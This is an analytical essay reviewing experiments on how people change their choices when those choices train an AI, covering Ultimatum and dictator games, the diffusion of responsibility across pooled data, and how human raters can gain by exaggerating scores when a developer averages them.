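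In *AI assessment changes human behavior*, Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse (2025) found that job and university applicants present themselves as more analytical when an AI assesses them, because they believe that AI values analytical qualities. In the Ultimatum game, an analytical player would presumably take the money even when the offer was low. If people had wanted to impress the AI in this way, they should have accepted more low offers, but the training groups accepted fewer. This comparison is only a hint, because the two settings differ a great deal and applicants have much more at stake than players of a six-minute game.

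TRIADS, the university institute that funded the research, describes another version in which participants knew that nobody in the study would ever meet the AI. The results were again very similar, which makes it less likely that people rejected low offers in the hope of a favour in return. Participants might still have imagined that the AI would deal with people elsewhere, or they might have reacted to the words "train AI" without thinking about who would be affected.

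The two 2023 experiments are probably among the five in the 2024 paper. Government Technology's account of the newer work begins with the same two designs in the same order. The 2023 paper also omits the results of its follow-up session, according to a footnote, and a follow-up session is central to the 2024 paper. The 2023 analyses included 213 and about 335 people, which fits loosely with the 2024 sample sizes. This evidence doesn't prove that the data are the same, but it is safer to count five experiments across the two papers than seven.

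### Did people form a habit?

The 2024 paper's new finding is that participants who had trained an AI in the first session kept playing the same way in a second, even though they were told that their responses would no longer train an AI. The second session took place two or three days after the first, according to Government Technology. Treiman and colleagues concluded that the new routine "had become habitual".

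These participants kept rejecting low offers in the second session, when there was no AI left to teach. If they believed the instructions, those rejections were no longer strategic feedback, so wanting to teach cannot explain everything they did. Whatever caused those later rejections may also have played some part in the first session.

Calling it a habit is a stronger claim. Psychologists usually use the word for a response that a familiar setting triggers automatically after much repetition, and that continues even when the person no longer wants the result. Kool told the newspaper that the initial experiment took about five minutes. If it followed the 2023 design, each person received twelve unfair offers in that time, which is very little practice for a response to become automatic and last through a gap of several days.

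The usual test for a habit is to make the outcome worthless and see whether the behaviour continues. Telling people that the training had ended removed only one reason for rejecting a low offer. A rejection still punished the proposer and spared the responder from accepting a bad deal. People in the control group, who weren't training an AI, also turned down low offers, presumably for reasons like these. Someone who rejected $2 in the second session may therefore have done so deliberately, and the persistence alone doesn't show that it was a habit.

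Several other explanations fit the same result. People may want to be consistent. Someone who turned down $3 on Monday to stand up for fairness might feel foolish accepting it on Thursday, especially for a few cents. They might also remember their rule, such as refusing anything under $4, and reuse it to save effort. This resembles a habit, but it depends on remembering the earlier choice.

Another explanation is that training the AI changed what people thought was fair. To decide what an AI should offer, a participant has to judge whether $3 out of $10 is acceptable, and they may then apply the same standard to their own dealings. Their later rejections would be sincere, even though they formed that standard during the training task.

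Other research suggests that a short game can change people's standards. *Advantageous and disadvantageous inequality aversion can be taught through learning* (2025) used a version of the Ultimatum game in which participants responded to unfair offers for themselves, learned about another person's preferences, and then responded for themselves again, with a different stranger making each offer. People could acquire an aversion to unequal splits this way, including splits that favoured them. Treiman's participants had no other person's preferences to learn from, so any new standard would have to come from their own choices. But the study shows that people's preferences can change during an Ultimatum game, so a change of standard is a serious alternative to habit.

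Some participants may also not have believed that the training was over, because they had recently been told the opposite and the game looked much the same. Participants also chose whether to return. If those who cared most about fairness were especially likely to return after training an AI, the returning training group would reject more low offers than the returning controls even if no individual had changed. Comparing each returning person's second session with their first would help detect this.

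Further experiments could separate these accounts, because they make different predictions:

- If the behaviour is a habit, it should grow stronger with more rounds in the first session and weaken when the experimenter changes the screen or the keys.
- If people want to be consistent, the behaviour should fade as they forget what they did, and reminding them of their earlier choices should strengthen it.
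- If training changed their standard of fairness, the behaviour should carry over to a new game that looks nothing like the first.

A developer might recover people's ordinary choices by changing the interface if the cause is a habit, but not if their standards have changed, because their later choices would then reflect what they now think. Whichever explanation is right, a researcher who wants to compare the same people with and without AI training should record their ordinary choices first, because a single session of training may affect later ones. Professional chatbot raters may do such tasks for months, but nobody has shown that rating affects their later judgements in this way.

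### Repeating the result

The evidence for the basic effect is consistent, and nearly all of it comes from one team. *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2025) reports three more experiments with an AI that would learn to respond to proposals, and participants again rejected unfair offers. Kool's research group, the CDM Lab, also lists a newer manuscript by the same three researchers, "Opting in? Information about AI training affects human behavior", as submitted for publication.

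No other laboratory appears to have repeated the Ultimatum game design. The closest independent evidence comes from *Artificial Intelligence, Ethics, and Intergenerational Responsibility* (Klockmann, von Schenk and Villeval, 2021), in which people's choices in dictator games trained an algorithm that would affect later participants. That study predates the 2023 paper, which was presented as the first to examine how people behave while training an AI.

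When the same team repeats an experiment, it guards against a chance result, but it does less to expose a problem that all the experiments share, such as instructions that hint at the expected answer. An outside group could check for such problems using the materials, data and analysis scripts that Treiman and colleagues have published for the 2023 experiments. Paying 213 participants about $10 an hour for six minutes' work would cost a little over $200 before the website's fees.

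## Why people reject more when they train an AI

Researchers have offered several explanations for the extra rejections in the Ultimatum game experiments. Kool first described them as an investment. He told TRIADS that participants who expected to meet their AI again saw that it was worth giving up a little money now "so that in the next session, I can cash in". Treiman and colleagues found that people training an AI for others rejected low offers about as often, and concluded that people want AI to be fair. By August 2024, Kool thought participants might not be planning at all. He told WashU that they "could just be taking the easy way out", and that the task may have brought out a natural tendency to reject offers that seem unfair.

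These rejections are strategic if people are planning or teaching. If the mention of AI training only makes people angrier about a low offer, they aren't trying to steer the AI, even though their rejections change its training data in the same way.

### Six explanations

Three of the possible explanations concern what the AI will do later. Participants may want better offers for themselves, or they may want the AI to treat everyone fairly. They may also expect that if they train a fair AI for someone else, another participant will do the same for them. Treiman and colleagues raised this last possibility and proposed running the experiment without a follow-up session, so that nobody could benefit from anyone else's training. The version in which no one in the study would meet the AI came close to that test and gave similar results.

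The other three explanations don't depend on the AI's later behaviour. People may feel watched and want to look fair. They may guess that the researchers hope to see fairness and try to act accordingly. Or the training instructions may draw attention to how unfair the offers are, so that a $2 offer provokes a stronger gut reaction. This would fit the finding that people who had trained an AI kept rejecting low offers after the training ended, when planning and teaching no longer gave them a reason to.

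### The problem with an AI that makes offers

Economists often model fairness by subtracting a penalty for being worse off than the other player. If a proposer offers x dollars out of 10, the proposer keeps 10 − x, so the gap between the two is 10 − 2x. For offers up to $5, the responder's value is then:

value of accepting = x − a(10 − 2x)

Here a is how much the responder dislikes each dollar of the gap. Rejecting is worth 0, because both players get nothing. For someone with a = 0.2, accepting $2 when the gap is $6 is worth 2 − (0.2 × 6), or 0.8, so they take the money.

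Training an AI could make the same person reject $2 in two ways. They might value rejecting the offer as a way to teach the AI. If teaching it is worth $1 to them, that outweighs the $0.80 they would get from accepting. Or the unequal split could bother them more. If a rises to 0.4, accepting is worth −$0.40, so they reject the offer even if they aren't trying to teach the AI anything.

Participants can also value the lesson for different reasons. A selfish participant values it because the AI will later offer them more, and a fair-minded one because the AI will make fairer offers to everybody. As long as the AI is learning to make offers, both should reject low ones.

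The 2023 data are weak evidence for a larger a over a lesson worth the same amount at every offer. The formula can be written as (1 + 2a)x − 10a, so a larger a makes each extra dollar matter more. A lesson of fixed value would make people less willing to accept, but no more sensitive to the size of the offer. Treiman and colleagues found that people training an AI were more sensitive to it. The regression coefficient for this extra sensitivity was 0.17 in the first experiment. In the second, it was 0.25 for people training an AI for themselves and 0.46 for those training one for others. The coefficient for the offer itself was about 2.

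That pattern fits a stronger dislike of unequal splits. It also fits people trying to teach the AI, if they think it is more important to reject a $1 offer than a $3 offer. People who only answered more carefully would also look more sensitive to the amount, because fewer of their choices would be random.

### Reversing the roles

In *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?*, Treiman and colleagues still had participants accept or reject offers of money, but the AI would now learn to respond to proposals. In a follow-up session, either the participants or other people would make proposals to it.

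If the AI will later receive offers rather than make them, a selfish planner should accept low offers now. Suppose the AI copies a participant's choices, and that participant will later offer it a share of $10. If they accept $2 now, they earn $2, and later they can offer the AI $2 and keep $8. If they reject $2 now, they earn nothing, and the AI will reject $2 from them too, so they may have to offer it $4 and keep $6. Rejecting therefore costs them $2 now and another $2 later. With an AI proposer, rejecting would also lose them money now, but it could bring a gain later.

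In three experiments, participants rejected unfair offers. Treiman and colleagues concluded that people training an AI were more inclined to rely on intuition than to work out how to earn the most.

This result is better evidence against planning than the earlier comparison between training for oneself and training for others. In that comparison, one group merely lacked a selfish reason to reject, whereas participants who would later make offers to the AI had a selfish reason to accept. If they were planning ahead, they should have rejected less often than people who weren't training an AI, so even an equal rejection rate would be evidence against planning. Showing that training strengthens a gut reaction, however, would require a higher rate.

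Reversing the roles also tests whether people want to help others, although the researchers framed the choice as one between intuition and personal gain. If other participants will make offers to the AI, a participant who offers $2 keeps $8 if the AI accepts and gets nothing if it rejects. Someone who wants those participants to earn more should accept low offers, and so should someone who hopes they will do the same in return.

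The table gives the change that each explanation predicts in rejections of low offers, compared with people who are not training an AI.

| Explanation | AI makes offers to the participant | AI makes offers to others | AI answers the participant's offers | AI answers others' offers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning for one's own gain | More | None | Fewer | None |
| Helping others, with or without a favour in return | None | More | None | Fewer |
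| Wanting the AI to insist on fair splits | More | More | More | More |
| Feeling watched and wanting to look fair | More | More | More | More |
| Pleasing researchers who seem to want fairness | More | More | More | More |
| A stronger gut reaction to unfairness | More | More | More | More |

The experiments count most clearly against personal gain as the main motive, but they do not distinguish between four explanations that make the same predictions. Even the prediction about fair splits depends on whether participants think fairness applies to machines. Some fair-minded people might see no reason for a machine to refuse a low offer, since it has no use for money.

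### Is the rejection intuitive?

People who want more than money can reject an unfair offer even after careful thought. In the model above, a person with a = 0.4 can think carefully about a $2 offer and still reject it, because accepting it has negative value for them. Treiman and colleagues treat rejection as the intuitive choice and acceptance as the deliberate one, which would follow if everyone who deliberated wanted only money.

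A participant might also reject low offers to make the AI a better bargainer. Suppose proposers know that one AI takes any offer and that another refuses anything below $4. They will offer the first AI $1 and the second $4. Anyone who imagines that the AI will bargain for a person has a good reason to teach it to refuse low offers. Participants who expect to face the AI themselves have less reason to do so, since they would pay the extra $3.

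Other participants may have planned ahead but misunderstood what the AI was learning. In everyday life, refusing a bad offer puts pressure on the person who made it. Participants who missed the change of roles might have thought their rejections would bring better offers, as they could when the AI was learning to propose.

Participants may also have thought that one person's choices would hardly affect an AI that learned from hundreds of people. In that case they had no future gain to plan for and should have behaved like people who weren't training an AI. This could explain why the prospect of later profit didn't make them accept more, but not why they rejected more.

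Evidence from ordinary Ultimatum games gives the intuitive account some support. The Wikipedia article *Ultimatum game* cites several studies in which people accepted more unfair offers when they had to wait before answering. If waiting lets a first reaction fade, these results suggest that the first reaction is often to refuse. A brain-imaging study, *The human dorsal anterior cingulate facilitates acceptance of unfair offers*, also gives the account some support. The dorsal anterior cingulate is a region towards the front of the brain that psychologists often associate with handling conflict between responses. If accepting a poor offer takes extra work of that kind, refusal may be closer to the default. But the 63 people in that study varied widely. They rejected an average of 44% of the offers that gave them less than the other player, with a standard deviation of 33 percentage points,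 so refusal was probably not the default for all of them.

Response times are harder to interpret. In *The impact of unfairness experience on cooperative behavior*, people took an average of 568 milliseconds to answer fair offers, 717 for moderately unfair ones and 775 for extremely unfair ones, and rejected 1%, 13% and 42% of them respectively. Unfair offers slowed people down, but those averages combine acceptances with rejections, and the delay may have come from either. Even a fast rejection isn't necessarily intuitive. People decide quickly when they clearly prefer one option, so someone who hates unfair splits will quickly reject a $1 offer.

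The 2023 experiments were badly suited to capturing first reactions because participants had to wait two seconds after seeing an offer before they could answer. That is enough time for initial annoyance to pass, at least in some people. If the extra rejections did come from a gut reaction, that reaction lasted through the two-second wait.

Most participants probably didn't calculate how their choices would affect their later earnings. They may still have had reasons for rejecting low offers, including reasons they would defend if asked. Treiman and colleagues describe the result as people embedding their "biases" into AI, but that description assumes the correct goal is the largest payment.

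### The webcam, the small stakes and the unexplained AI

The webcam picture is the most obvious feature of the 2023 design that is relevant to these explanations. Only the people training an AI saw it. The researchers meant it to remind them of the training, but a camera is also a familiar sign that somebody is watching.

The effect also appeared in a later experiment without the picture, but one group still read that an AI would learn from what they did. To test whether the effect comes from feeling watched, an experimenter would have to tell the control group, too, that a computer program was recording and analysing their choices.

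Rejecting a $2 offer cost a participant less than half a cent on average. Treiman and colleagues accept that this may have been too little to make people put their own earnings first. They suggest raising the reward to look for a point at which self-interest takes priority.

Both groups played for the same small sums, so the stakes can't explain why they differed. But small stakes let people act on other motives, such as fairness, annoyance or a wish to look good, without losing much money. They also give people little reason to plan, so someone who plans carefully about their salary may not bother in this game if later earnings amount to a few cents. The same caution applies when the roles are reversed, because a test gives only weak evidence against planning if planning could earn people very little.

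Participants in the 2023 experiments also had to guess how the AI would learn, and the same rejection could have opposite effects depending on the AI's goal. An AI whose goal is to earn money learns to offer more when people refuse $2. But Treiman and colleagues point out that the AI could instead have aimed to leave the participant with as little as possible. A refusal achieves that goal, so the AI would learn to repeat the offer. Few participants are likely to have imagined an AI with this goal, but the example shows why an experimenter can learn little about a person's plan from a rejection without also knowing what that person believed about the AI.

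The worry about experimenter demand is easier to answer. Every participant played against both human and AI partners and could easily guess that the researchers were comparing the two, yet participants treated both alike. The comparison between training and not training was harder to guess, because each person saw only one version of the game. If participants didn't change their behavior to suit the more obvious comparison, they seem unlikely to have done so for the less obvious one. Still, the people training an AI were reminded of this every round, and some may have decided that they should set a good example.

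### Performing for an AI

Across twelve studies, Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse found that people tend to present themselves as more analytical to an AI. This "AI assessment effect" suggests that if people feel watched, imagining an AI audience may change their behavior in a different direction than imagining a human one.

Most people seem to regard careful thought as a good quality in general. *Folk Thinking, Fast and Slow* reports 13 studies with 3,066 participants, who read short descriptions of someone reasoning and consistently rated slow, deliberate reasoning above quick intuition. A participant who wanted to impress an AI would therefore have good reason to look calculating and take the money, but people training an AI proposer took the money less often than the control group.

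This makes it unlikely that participants were trying to show an AI how analytical they were. They could still have been trying to look good to the researchers or to themselves, since refusing an unfair offer can look principled. Some may also think that refusing $2 is the well-reasoned choice, so refusing could make them look both fair and analytical.

The two kinds of study also differ in what the AI does with the answers. An AI that assesses job applicants is judging them, and they want to pass. An AI in training learns from people and doesn't decide whether they are rewarded for performing well. Raters of chatbot answers are closer to the second situation, unless their employer also uses software to check their work. In that case they are in both situations at once, and may try to give the ratings they think will pass the check.

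### An experiment to separate the explanations

A better experiment would first make clear to participants how their choices affect the AI. Each participant would train their own AI under a rule that can be stated in one sentence. An AI that makes offers would propose the smallest amount the participant usually accepts. An AI that responds to offers would accept whatever the participant usually accepts. Before playing, participants would have to say correctly what the AI will do if they reject every $2 offer. They would also receive the full dollar amount from one randomly chosen round, which would make each rejection 20 times as costly as in 2023.

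The experimenter would then randomly assign each person to one of the two AIs, which that person would meet in a later session. Half of each group would learn that their choices will train the AI. The other half would read the same description of the training and see the same screens, but would learn that the researchers will delete their choices before training and use a ready-made AI instead. Everyone would know that the researchers can see their answers.

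This comparison separates the aims that people have for the AI from everything else:

- Planners should reject more low offers when their data will train an AI that makes offers, and fewer when their data will train an AI that answers them.
- People who want the AI to insist on fair splits should reject more in both cases.
- If people feel watched, want to please the researchers or simply react more strongly to unfairness, deleting the data should make little difference. Both halves should reject more than a separate control group that hears nothing about AI.

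With four groups of about 126 people each, the experiment would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation between the two AIs in the effect of using the data. The whole training effect in 2023 was roughly that size.

If the last of these patterns appeared, further groups could help test the remaining explanations. In one group, the answers would stay on participants' own computers, and the researchers would see only the total payment. This should shrink the effect if participants were trying to look good to the researchers. A second group would read that the researchers expect people who train an AI to accept more low offers, which should reverse the effect if participants were trying to do what the researchers wanted. A third group would wait ten seconds before each answer.

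The control group would also have to wait, because a delay seems to make people accept more unfair offers whether or not they are training an AI. The difference between the two groups would shrink after the wait if it came from a gut reaction. If the difference remained despite the wait, the privacy and the opposite hint, the training task had probably changed what participants thought was fair.

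## Sharing experiments that vary who is affected and whose data count

In two experiments in 2020, Klockmann and colleagues had students divide money in dictator games. An algorithm learned from the students' choices and then divided more money. The researchers told the students exactly how the algorithm would learn and paid them enough to care. Both steps make it easier to find out why people change their choices when they train an AI.

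The two experiments test whether people's choices depend on the effect their data will have. One varied whom the algorithm's decision affected, and the other varied how many people's data the algorithm learned from. Every student knew about the training, so neither experiment measures the effect of knowing about it.

### Thirty choices by a student and one by an algorithm

The students, from Goethe University Frankfurt, took part over Zoom with their cameras off. Each first completed five tedious tasks, looking for a sequence of digits in a grid of zeros and ones, so that they would feel they had earned the money. The experimenters then formed anonymous pairs and made one student in each pair the decider. The decider made 30 choices between two ways of splitting points with the other student, the receiver. A hundred points were worth €1. In each choice, the selfish option gave the decider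 at least as many points as the other option.

In some games, the decider had more than the receiver whichever option the decider picked, and in others the decider had less either way. In the rest, the choice determined which of the two had more.

A random forest then made a 31st choice for the pair, in a game the decider had not seen. This standard prediction method combines the votes of many decision trees, each of which sorts cases by a series of simple tests. It used the payoffs in the chosen and rejected options, with their sums and differences, to predict what the decider would have picked. The experimenters paid the pair for that choice and for one of the 30 earlier ones, drawn at random, so the algorithm's choice was worth as much as all 30 of the decider's. Students read about this before they started. They earned €13 to €14 on average for about 45 minutes.

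### The weight people put on someone else's money

The share of selfish choices is one measure of the decider's behaviour. The other comes from a formula for how much a decider values a split:

u = (1 − αs − βr) × πD + (αs + βr) × πR

Here πD is the decider's payoff and πR is the receiver's. s is 1 when the decider has less than the receiver and 0 otherwise, and r is 1 when the decider has more and 0 otherwise. So the decider values a weighted average of the two payoffs, where the weight on the receiver's payoff is α when the decider is behind and β when the decider is ahead.

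Someone with both weights at 0 is purely selfish, and someone with both at 0.5 cares only about the total. A decider with a negative α is envious and would like a better-off receiver to have less. The Ultimatum game formula represents this envy as a dislike of unequal splits, with the sign reversed, so a = 0.2 there corresponds to α = −0.2 here.

Suppose the selfish option gives the decider 700 points and the receiver 300, while the generous option gives them 600 and 500. With β = 0.4, the selfish option is worth (0.6 × 700) + (0.4 × 300), or 540, and the generous option is worth 560. With β = 0.25, the values are 600 and 575, so the same person would choose the selfish option.

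Klockmann and colleagues estimated one α and one β for each group of deciders, using a logistic choice rule like the Bradley–Terry model's. In the baseline group, where the algorithm learned from one decider and decided only for that decider's pair, α was 0.082 and β was 0.395. These deciders valued a point for a richer receiver at about 9% of a point for themselves, and a point for a poorer receiver at about 65%.

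### Training an algorithm for a later pair

The first experiment had 161 deciders in five groups. For four of the groups, the researchers changed what followed from the training:

- **Later pair:** the decider's choices also supplied half the training data for an algorithm that would decide for two future students.
- **Later pair with profit:** the decider would also receive half of what that algorithm gave the future decider, and the receiver half of what it gave the future receiver.
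- **Later pair with possible swap:** the same, except that the two students had a 50% chance of receiving each other's profit.
- **Swap only:** there was no later pair, but the decider and receiver had a 50% chance of exchanging what the algorithm gave them in the 31st game.

In the table, conflict games are those where the decider and the receiver did better with different options.

| Group | Deciders | Selfish choices, all games | Selfish choices, conflict games | α | β |
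|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 34 | 70.3% | 66.0% | 0.082 | 0.395 |
| Later pair | 34 | 71.1% | 68.3% | 0.070 | 0.341 |
| Later pair with profit | 30 | 73.0% | 73.0% | −0.041 | 0.343 |
| Later pair with possible swap | 31 | 58.7% | 48.4% | 0.246 | 0.506 |
| Swap only | 32 | 63.9% | 58.2% | 0.123 | 0.492 |

Klockmann and colleagues expected deciders to be a little more generous when their data would affect a later pair, and more selfish when they would profit from it. They found neither effect. The baseline and the two groups that faced no swap did not differ significantly on any measure of generosity, so learning that the algorithm's decision would affect strangers apparently made no difference.

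The groups were too small to rule out a modest effect. Judging by the standard errors, the later-pair group could have been anywhere from about 7 points less selfish than the baseline group to about 9 points more. The researchers had planned for groups of 30 to detect a difference of about 7 points, but the deciders varied so much that the difference would have had to be about 11 points to have an 80% chance of being detected.

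The clear change came when a possible swap meant that deciders might receive the profit intended for the receiver. Selfish choices fell from 73.0% to 58.7% (p < 0.001), and in the conflict games from 73.0% to 48.4%. This difference remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

### How much of the drop self-interest can explain

A swap gives even a selfish person a reason to look after the receiver. In the group with a later pair and a possible swap, each choice could earn the decider money in three ways. The direct payment and the algorithm's choice for their own pair each brought them the decider's amount. The profit from the later pair was half of one student's amount, with an equal chance of either, so on average it was worth a quarter of each. Adding these up gives:

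expected income = πD + πD + ¼(πD + πR) = 2.25πD + 0.25πR

The receiver's amount gets 10% of the total weight. A purely selfish decider should therefore behave as if α and β had both risen by 0.1. They should give up money only when the receiver gains more than nine times what they lose, so they would choose the selfish option in 80% of the games instead of all of them.

α was 0.287 higher than in the profit group, and β was 0.163 higher. Self-interest could account for about a third of the increase in α and three-fifths of the increase in β. The remaining increase in α is about two and a half times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be chance. The remaining increase in β is only about one standard error, so self-interest alone could explain the whole increase. The extra generosity was therefore clearest towards receivers who already had more than the decider.

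The percentages are harder to interpret because the fall of 14 points is smaller than the 20 predicted for a purely selfish person. But deciders in the profit group already chose the generous option in 27% of games. These presumably included many in which it cost them little and helped the receiver a lot, which are the games where a swap would have changed a selfish person's choice.

In the swap-only group, the receiver's amount made up 25% of the decider's expected income, so selfish deciders had more reason to be generous than in the group with the later pair. Yet deciders in the swap-only group chose the selfish option somewhat more often, 63.9% of the time against 58.7% (p = 0.081), and the gap was larger in the conflict games (p = 0.039). This is weak evidence that people cared about the later pair once a swap was possible, because the differences were mostly no longer significant after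 the corrections.

Klockmann and colleagues compare the result to a thought experiment by the philosopher John Rawls, in which people choose a society's rules behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing what position they will hold in it. In their reading, people took responsibility for the later pair only when they too could be harmed by the algorithm's decision. They kept that conclusion in the version published in the *Journal of Economic Behavior & Organization* in 2022.

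The swap may simply have made people consider the receiver's payoff more carefully. Deciders who faced it averaged 13.9 seconds per choice, compared with 9.9 seconds in the profit group, including a compulsory three-second wait. The swap rule was also harder to understand, which alone may explain the extra time. The researchers had not planned this analysis, and the times can't show what anyone was thinking about.

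### Sharing the training with other people

The second experiment studied pivotality, or how much one person's data determine what the trained system does. *Artificial Intelligence, Ethics, and Diffused Pivotality* (Klockmann, von Schenk and Villeval, 2022) used the same 30 games and the same kind of algorithm, but changed the source of the training data.

| Training arrangement | Decider's share of the data | Deciders | Selfish choices, all games | Selfish choices, conflict games |
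|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own data decide for own pair (baseline) | 100% | 34 | 70.3% | 66.0% |
| Data shared with one other decider | 50% | 34 | 77.3% | 80.1% |
| Data pooled with 99 other deciders | 1% | 29 | 79.2% | 80.3% |
| Own data decide for a pair of strangers | 100% of the strangers' algorithm | 30 | 70.9% | 68.5% |

Deciders were more selfish when other people's choices also trained the algorithm. The difference from the baseline was significant at the 5% level both when one other person's choices were included (p = 0.045) and when 99 other people's were (p = 0.025). The weight on a poorer receiver's money, β, fell from about 0.39 to about 0.25 in both groups. That drop is enough to change the choice in the example with 700 and 300 points.

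Pooling reduces both the decider's responsibility for what the algorithm does and the money they can earn by influencing it. The group that trained an algorithm for strangers separates these two effects. These deciders had full control over the strangers' payoffs but could earn nothing from the algorithm's choice, because another decider's data determined their own payment. If lost income had caused the extra selfishness, they should have resembled the people whose data the researchers pooled, but they resembled the baseline (p = 0.88).

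Klockmann and colleagues therefore explain the result by responsibility. People who want to keep money and still think well of themselves can tell themselves that their choice makes no difference. Economists also study this excuse outside AI. For example, Brütt, Schram and Sonnemans (2020), in *Endogenous group formation and responsibility diffusion*, varied pivotality (whether one person's choice decides the outcome) in group decisions.

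In *Intermediated Social Preferences* (Chen, 2019), online workers graded another person's data entry and decided how to split a bonus. They were less generous when they heard that a new procurement algorithm might set the split. Workers were more generous when Chen averaged their decisions with other graders' or drew one grader's decision at random, but only relative to what Chen calls the "asocial" treatment. The comparison doesn't show that pooling makes people more generous than deciding alone, so it doesn't contradict the pivotality result.

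Pooling added surprisingly little to the effect of sharing. Going from sole control to half control raised selfish choices by 7 points, and going from half to 1% raised them by only 2 more. People may stop feeling responsible as soon as anyone else contributes. But the sharing group also differed in that its algorithm decided for the other decider's pair as well.

After the 30 choices, the researchers also asked all deciders except the baseline group to predict what the algorithm would do in three other games. For each extra selfish prediction, a decider's share of selfish choices was about 9 percentage points higher. The link was strongest among those training for strangers, at 13.5 points, and not significant among those in the pool of 100, at 5.3 points. Klockmann and colleagues conclude that beliefs about others matter only to people who have some responsibility. But the difference between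 those two figures could be due to chance, and people may have assumed that others would choose as they just had.

### How solid the pivotality result is

Both experiments used the same 34 baseline deciders. If those students happened to be unusually generous, every comparison with them in the pivotality experiment would exaggerate the effect of sharing the data. This is somewhat less likely because the group that trained for strangers consisted of different people and gave nearly the same result as the baseline. That group differed from the pool of 100 by 8.3 points, a little over twice the standard error, and from the sharing group by 6.4 points, slightly less than twice the standard error.

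The researchers registered both experiments in advance, but they tested three differences from the baseline in the second. With a standard correction for three tests, no difference in the share of selfish choices across all games would be significant. Both differences in the conflict games, which are the most relevant to fairness, would remain significant. The sharing group had 61 deciders, but the researchers used only the 34 who took part in the same period as the other groups.

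The finding about strangers has changed between versions. An earlier version of *Artificial Intelligence, Ethics, and Diffused Pivotality* (Klockmann, von Schenk and Villeval, 2021) reported that people chose more equal splits when their data affected only others. The 2022 working paper, the source of the figures above, reports no such difference. The journal version, *Artificial intelligence, distributional fairness, and pivotality* (Klockmann, von Schenk and Villeval, 2025), keeps the main conclusion that diffused responsibility made people more selfish and that incentives do not explain this.

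Each group had about 30 deciders, nearly all of them students at one university and many of them studying economics, so the result needs repeating elsewhere. The researchers also acknowledge that few real systems learn from a single person. They used that case as a hypothetical baseline for measuring the effect of adding other people's data.

### Why strangers seemed to matter in the Ultimatum game

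In the Ultimatum game, people gave up money to train an AI that only others would meet. The Frankfurt students were no more generous when their data affected others. These results may be compatible because the experiments had different control groups. Treiman and colleagues compared people who were training an AI with people who were not, while everyone in Klockmann and colleagues' comparison was training one. If training an AI in itself makes people fairer, the Frankfurt baseline already included that effect.

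Both sets of experiments also compared training an AI that participants would meet themselves with training one that other people would meet, and neither found a detectable difference.

*Training and Oversight of Algorithms in Social Decision-Making* reports an experiment that comes closer to showing whether training an algorithm makes people fairer in sharing games. The researchers asked 1,290 people online to divide money between themselves and an anonymous other person, and told some of them that their answers were input for a decision-making algorithm. When the algorithm had no preset preferences, giving it input did not significantly change how people divided the money. So the awareness effect in the Ultimatum game may not extend to sharing, and the different control groups may be only part of the explanation.

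That experiment did find one effect of algorithms, which was that people answered more selfishly when they started from a selfish algorithm's default answers. They also thought that selfish defaults influenced them less than generous ones did. A rater who corrects an AI's suggestion is in a similar position, unlike one who starts with an empty form.

Punishing may also feel different from giving, and people may be more inclined to teach an AI fairness when they have just received a bad offer. A responder who is offered $2 out of $10 can blame the other player and punish them by rejecting the offer. A decider, who has no one to punish, has to teach fairness by giving money to a receiver who has done nothing to earn it beyond the tasks that both completed.

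Fairness also cost far less in the Ultimatum game. Turning down $1 cost a responder about 0.2 cents on average, while giving up €1 in one of the 30 sharing games cost a decider about 3.3 cents in direct payment alone. In the baseline it cost roughly as much again through the algorithm, because the choice also trained the algorithm to give the decider less. Someone might willingly give up a fifth of a cent for fairness but hesitate at six cents. But deciders who trained the algorithm for strangers paid only the direct cost and were no more generous than those in the baseline, so roughly doubling the cost had no visible effect. The much larger difference between the two games might still matter.

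The Frankfurt students also knew what the algorithm would learn from their data. It would predict their own choices, so someone who took the money knew it would learn to do the same. Participants in the 2023 Ultimatum games had to guess what the AI would learn from them. An experiment in which the same people played both games, with the same stakes and with a group that trained no AI, would show which of these differences matters.

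### Datasets with thousands of raters

Someone who supplies one in 5,000 of a dataset's ratings contributes a far smaller share than anyone in the Frankfurt experiment did. Applying the result to chatbot raters is also an extrapolation, because the students were dividing real money and most raters have no money at stake in which answer wins. Raters' selfishness would have to take another form. A paid rater could skim long answers to save time, and a user could reward whatever they personally enjoy without thinking about other users.

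If responsibility does weaken as soon as others contribute, it would already be weaker in ordinary annotation teams. The 40 contractors who worked on InstructGPT each supplied about 2.5% of the human data on average, which is much closer to a share in the pool of 100 than to sole control. Adding thousands more raters might change each person's behaviour very little. People who train their own video feed by swiping past clips are closer to sole control, because their choices have a large effect on what they see next.

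Because raters share this shift, it would not cancel out in a large dataset. Each of 100 deciders can correctly think that their own choice hardly matters, but if all of them become more selfish, the algorithm is trained on more selfish data. In the conflict games, pooling raised selfish choices by 14 points, enough to reverse a narrow majority. Klockmann and colleagues see this as a reason to give machines explicit ethical rules instead of relying on pooled choices.

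Low pivotality could also make some feedback more sincere, because people have little reason to teach the AI when their own data barely affect it. The 79% in the pool of 100 may be closer to how students ordinarily share money than the baseline's 70%, since some students in the baseline may have been trying to set the algorithm a good example. The experiment had no group without an algorithm, so it cannot show which figure is closer to ordinary behaviour.

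Raters usually don't know how much their answers count, so their behaviour depends on how much they think they count. A developer could test this by telling some raters that they are one of ten people training a model and others that they are one of 10,000, then comparing how long each group spends on each answer and how often it departs from the guidelines.

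## Why a rater can gain by exaggerating

A rater who supplies only a small share of the data may still care what the AI learns. She may want a model that suits her, or one she thinks would be better for everybody. Either way, under many common ways of combining reports, she can bring the result closer to what she wants by reporting something other than her sincere view.

### Scores, means and medians

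Suppose five raters score a chatbot answer from 0 to 10, and the developer trains on the mean. Four of them think the answer deserves 6 and the fifth thinks it deserves 8. If everyone reports sincerely, the mean is (4 × 6 + 8) / 5, or 6.4. If the fifth rater reports 10 instead, the mean rises to (4 × 6 + 10) / 5, or 6.8. She gains by exaggerating because the mean is now closer to the 8 she thinks the answer deserves.

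The other four can respond by each reporting 5, which brings the mean to (20 + 10) / 5, or 6, as they wanted. The fifth rater can't push it back up because the scale stops at 10. Now nobody can do better by changing their own report. The result is reasonable, but the scores are four 5s and a 10, and nobody holds either opinion. A developer who used the scores to measure disagreement would find a gap of five points when the real one is two.

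If everyone is sincere, the median, which is the middle score when the scores are sorted, is 6. It is still 6 if the fifth rater reports 10, because raising a score that is already above the middle doesn't change the middle score. More generally, a rater whose sincere score is above or below the median can only move the median away from their own view. This makes the median strategyproof, meaning that no one can gain by misreporting.

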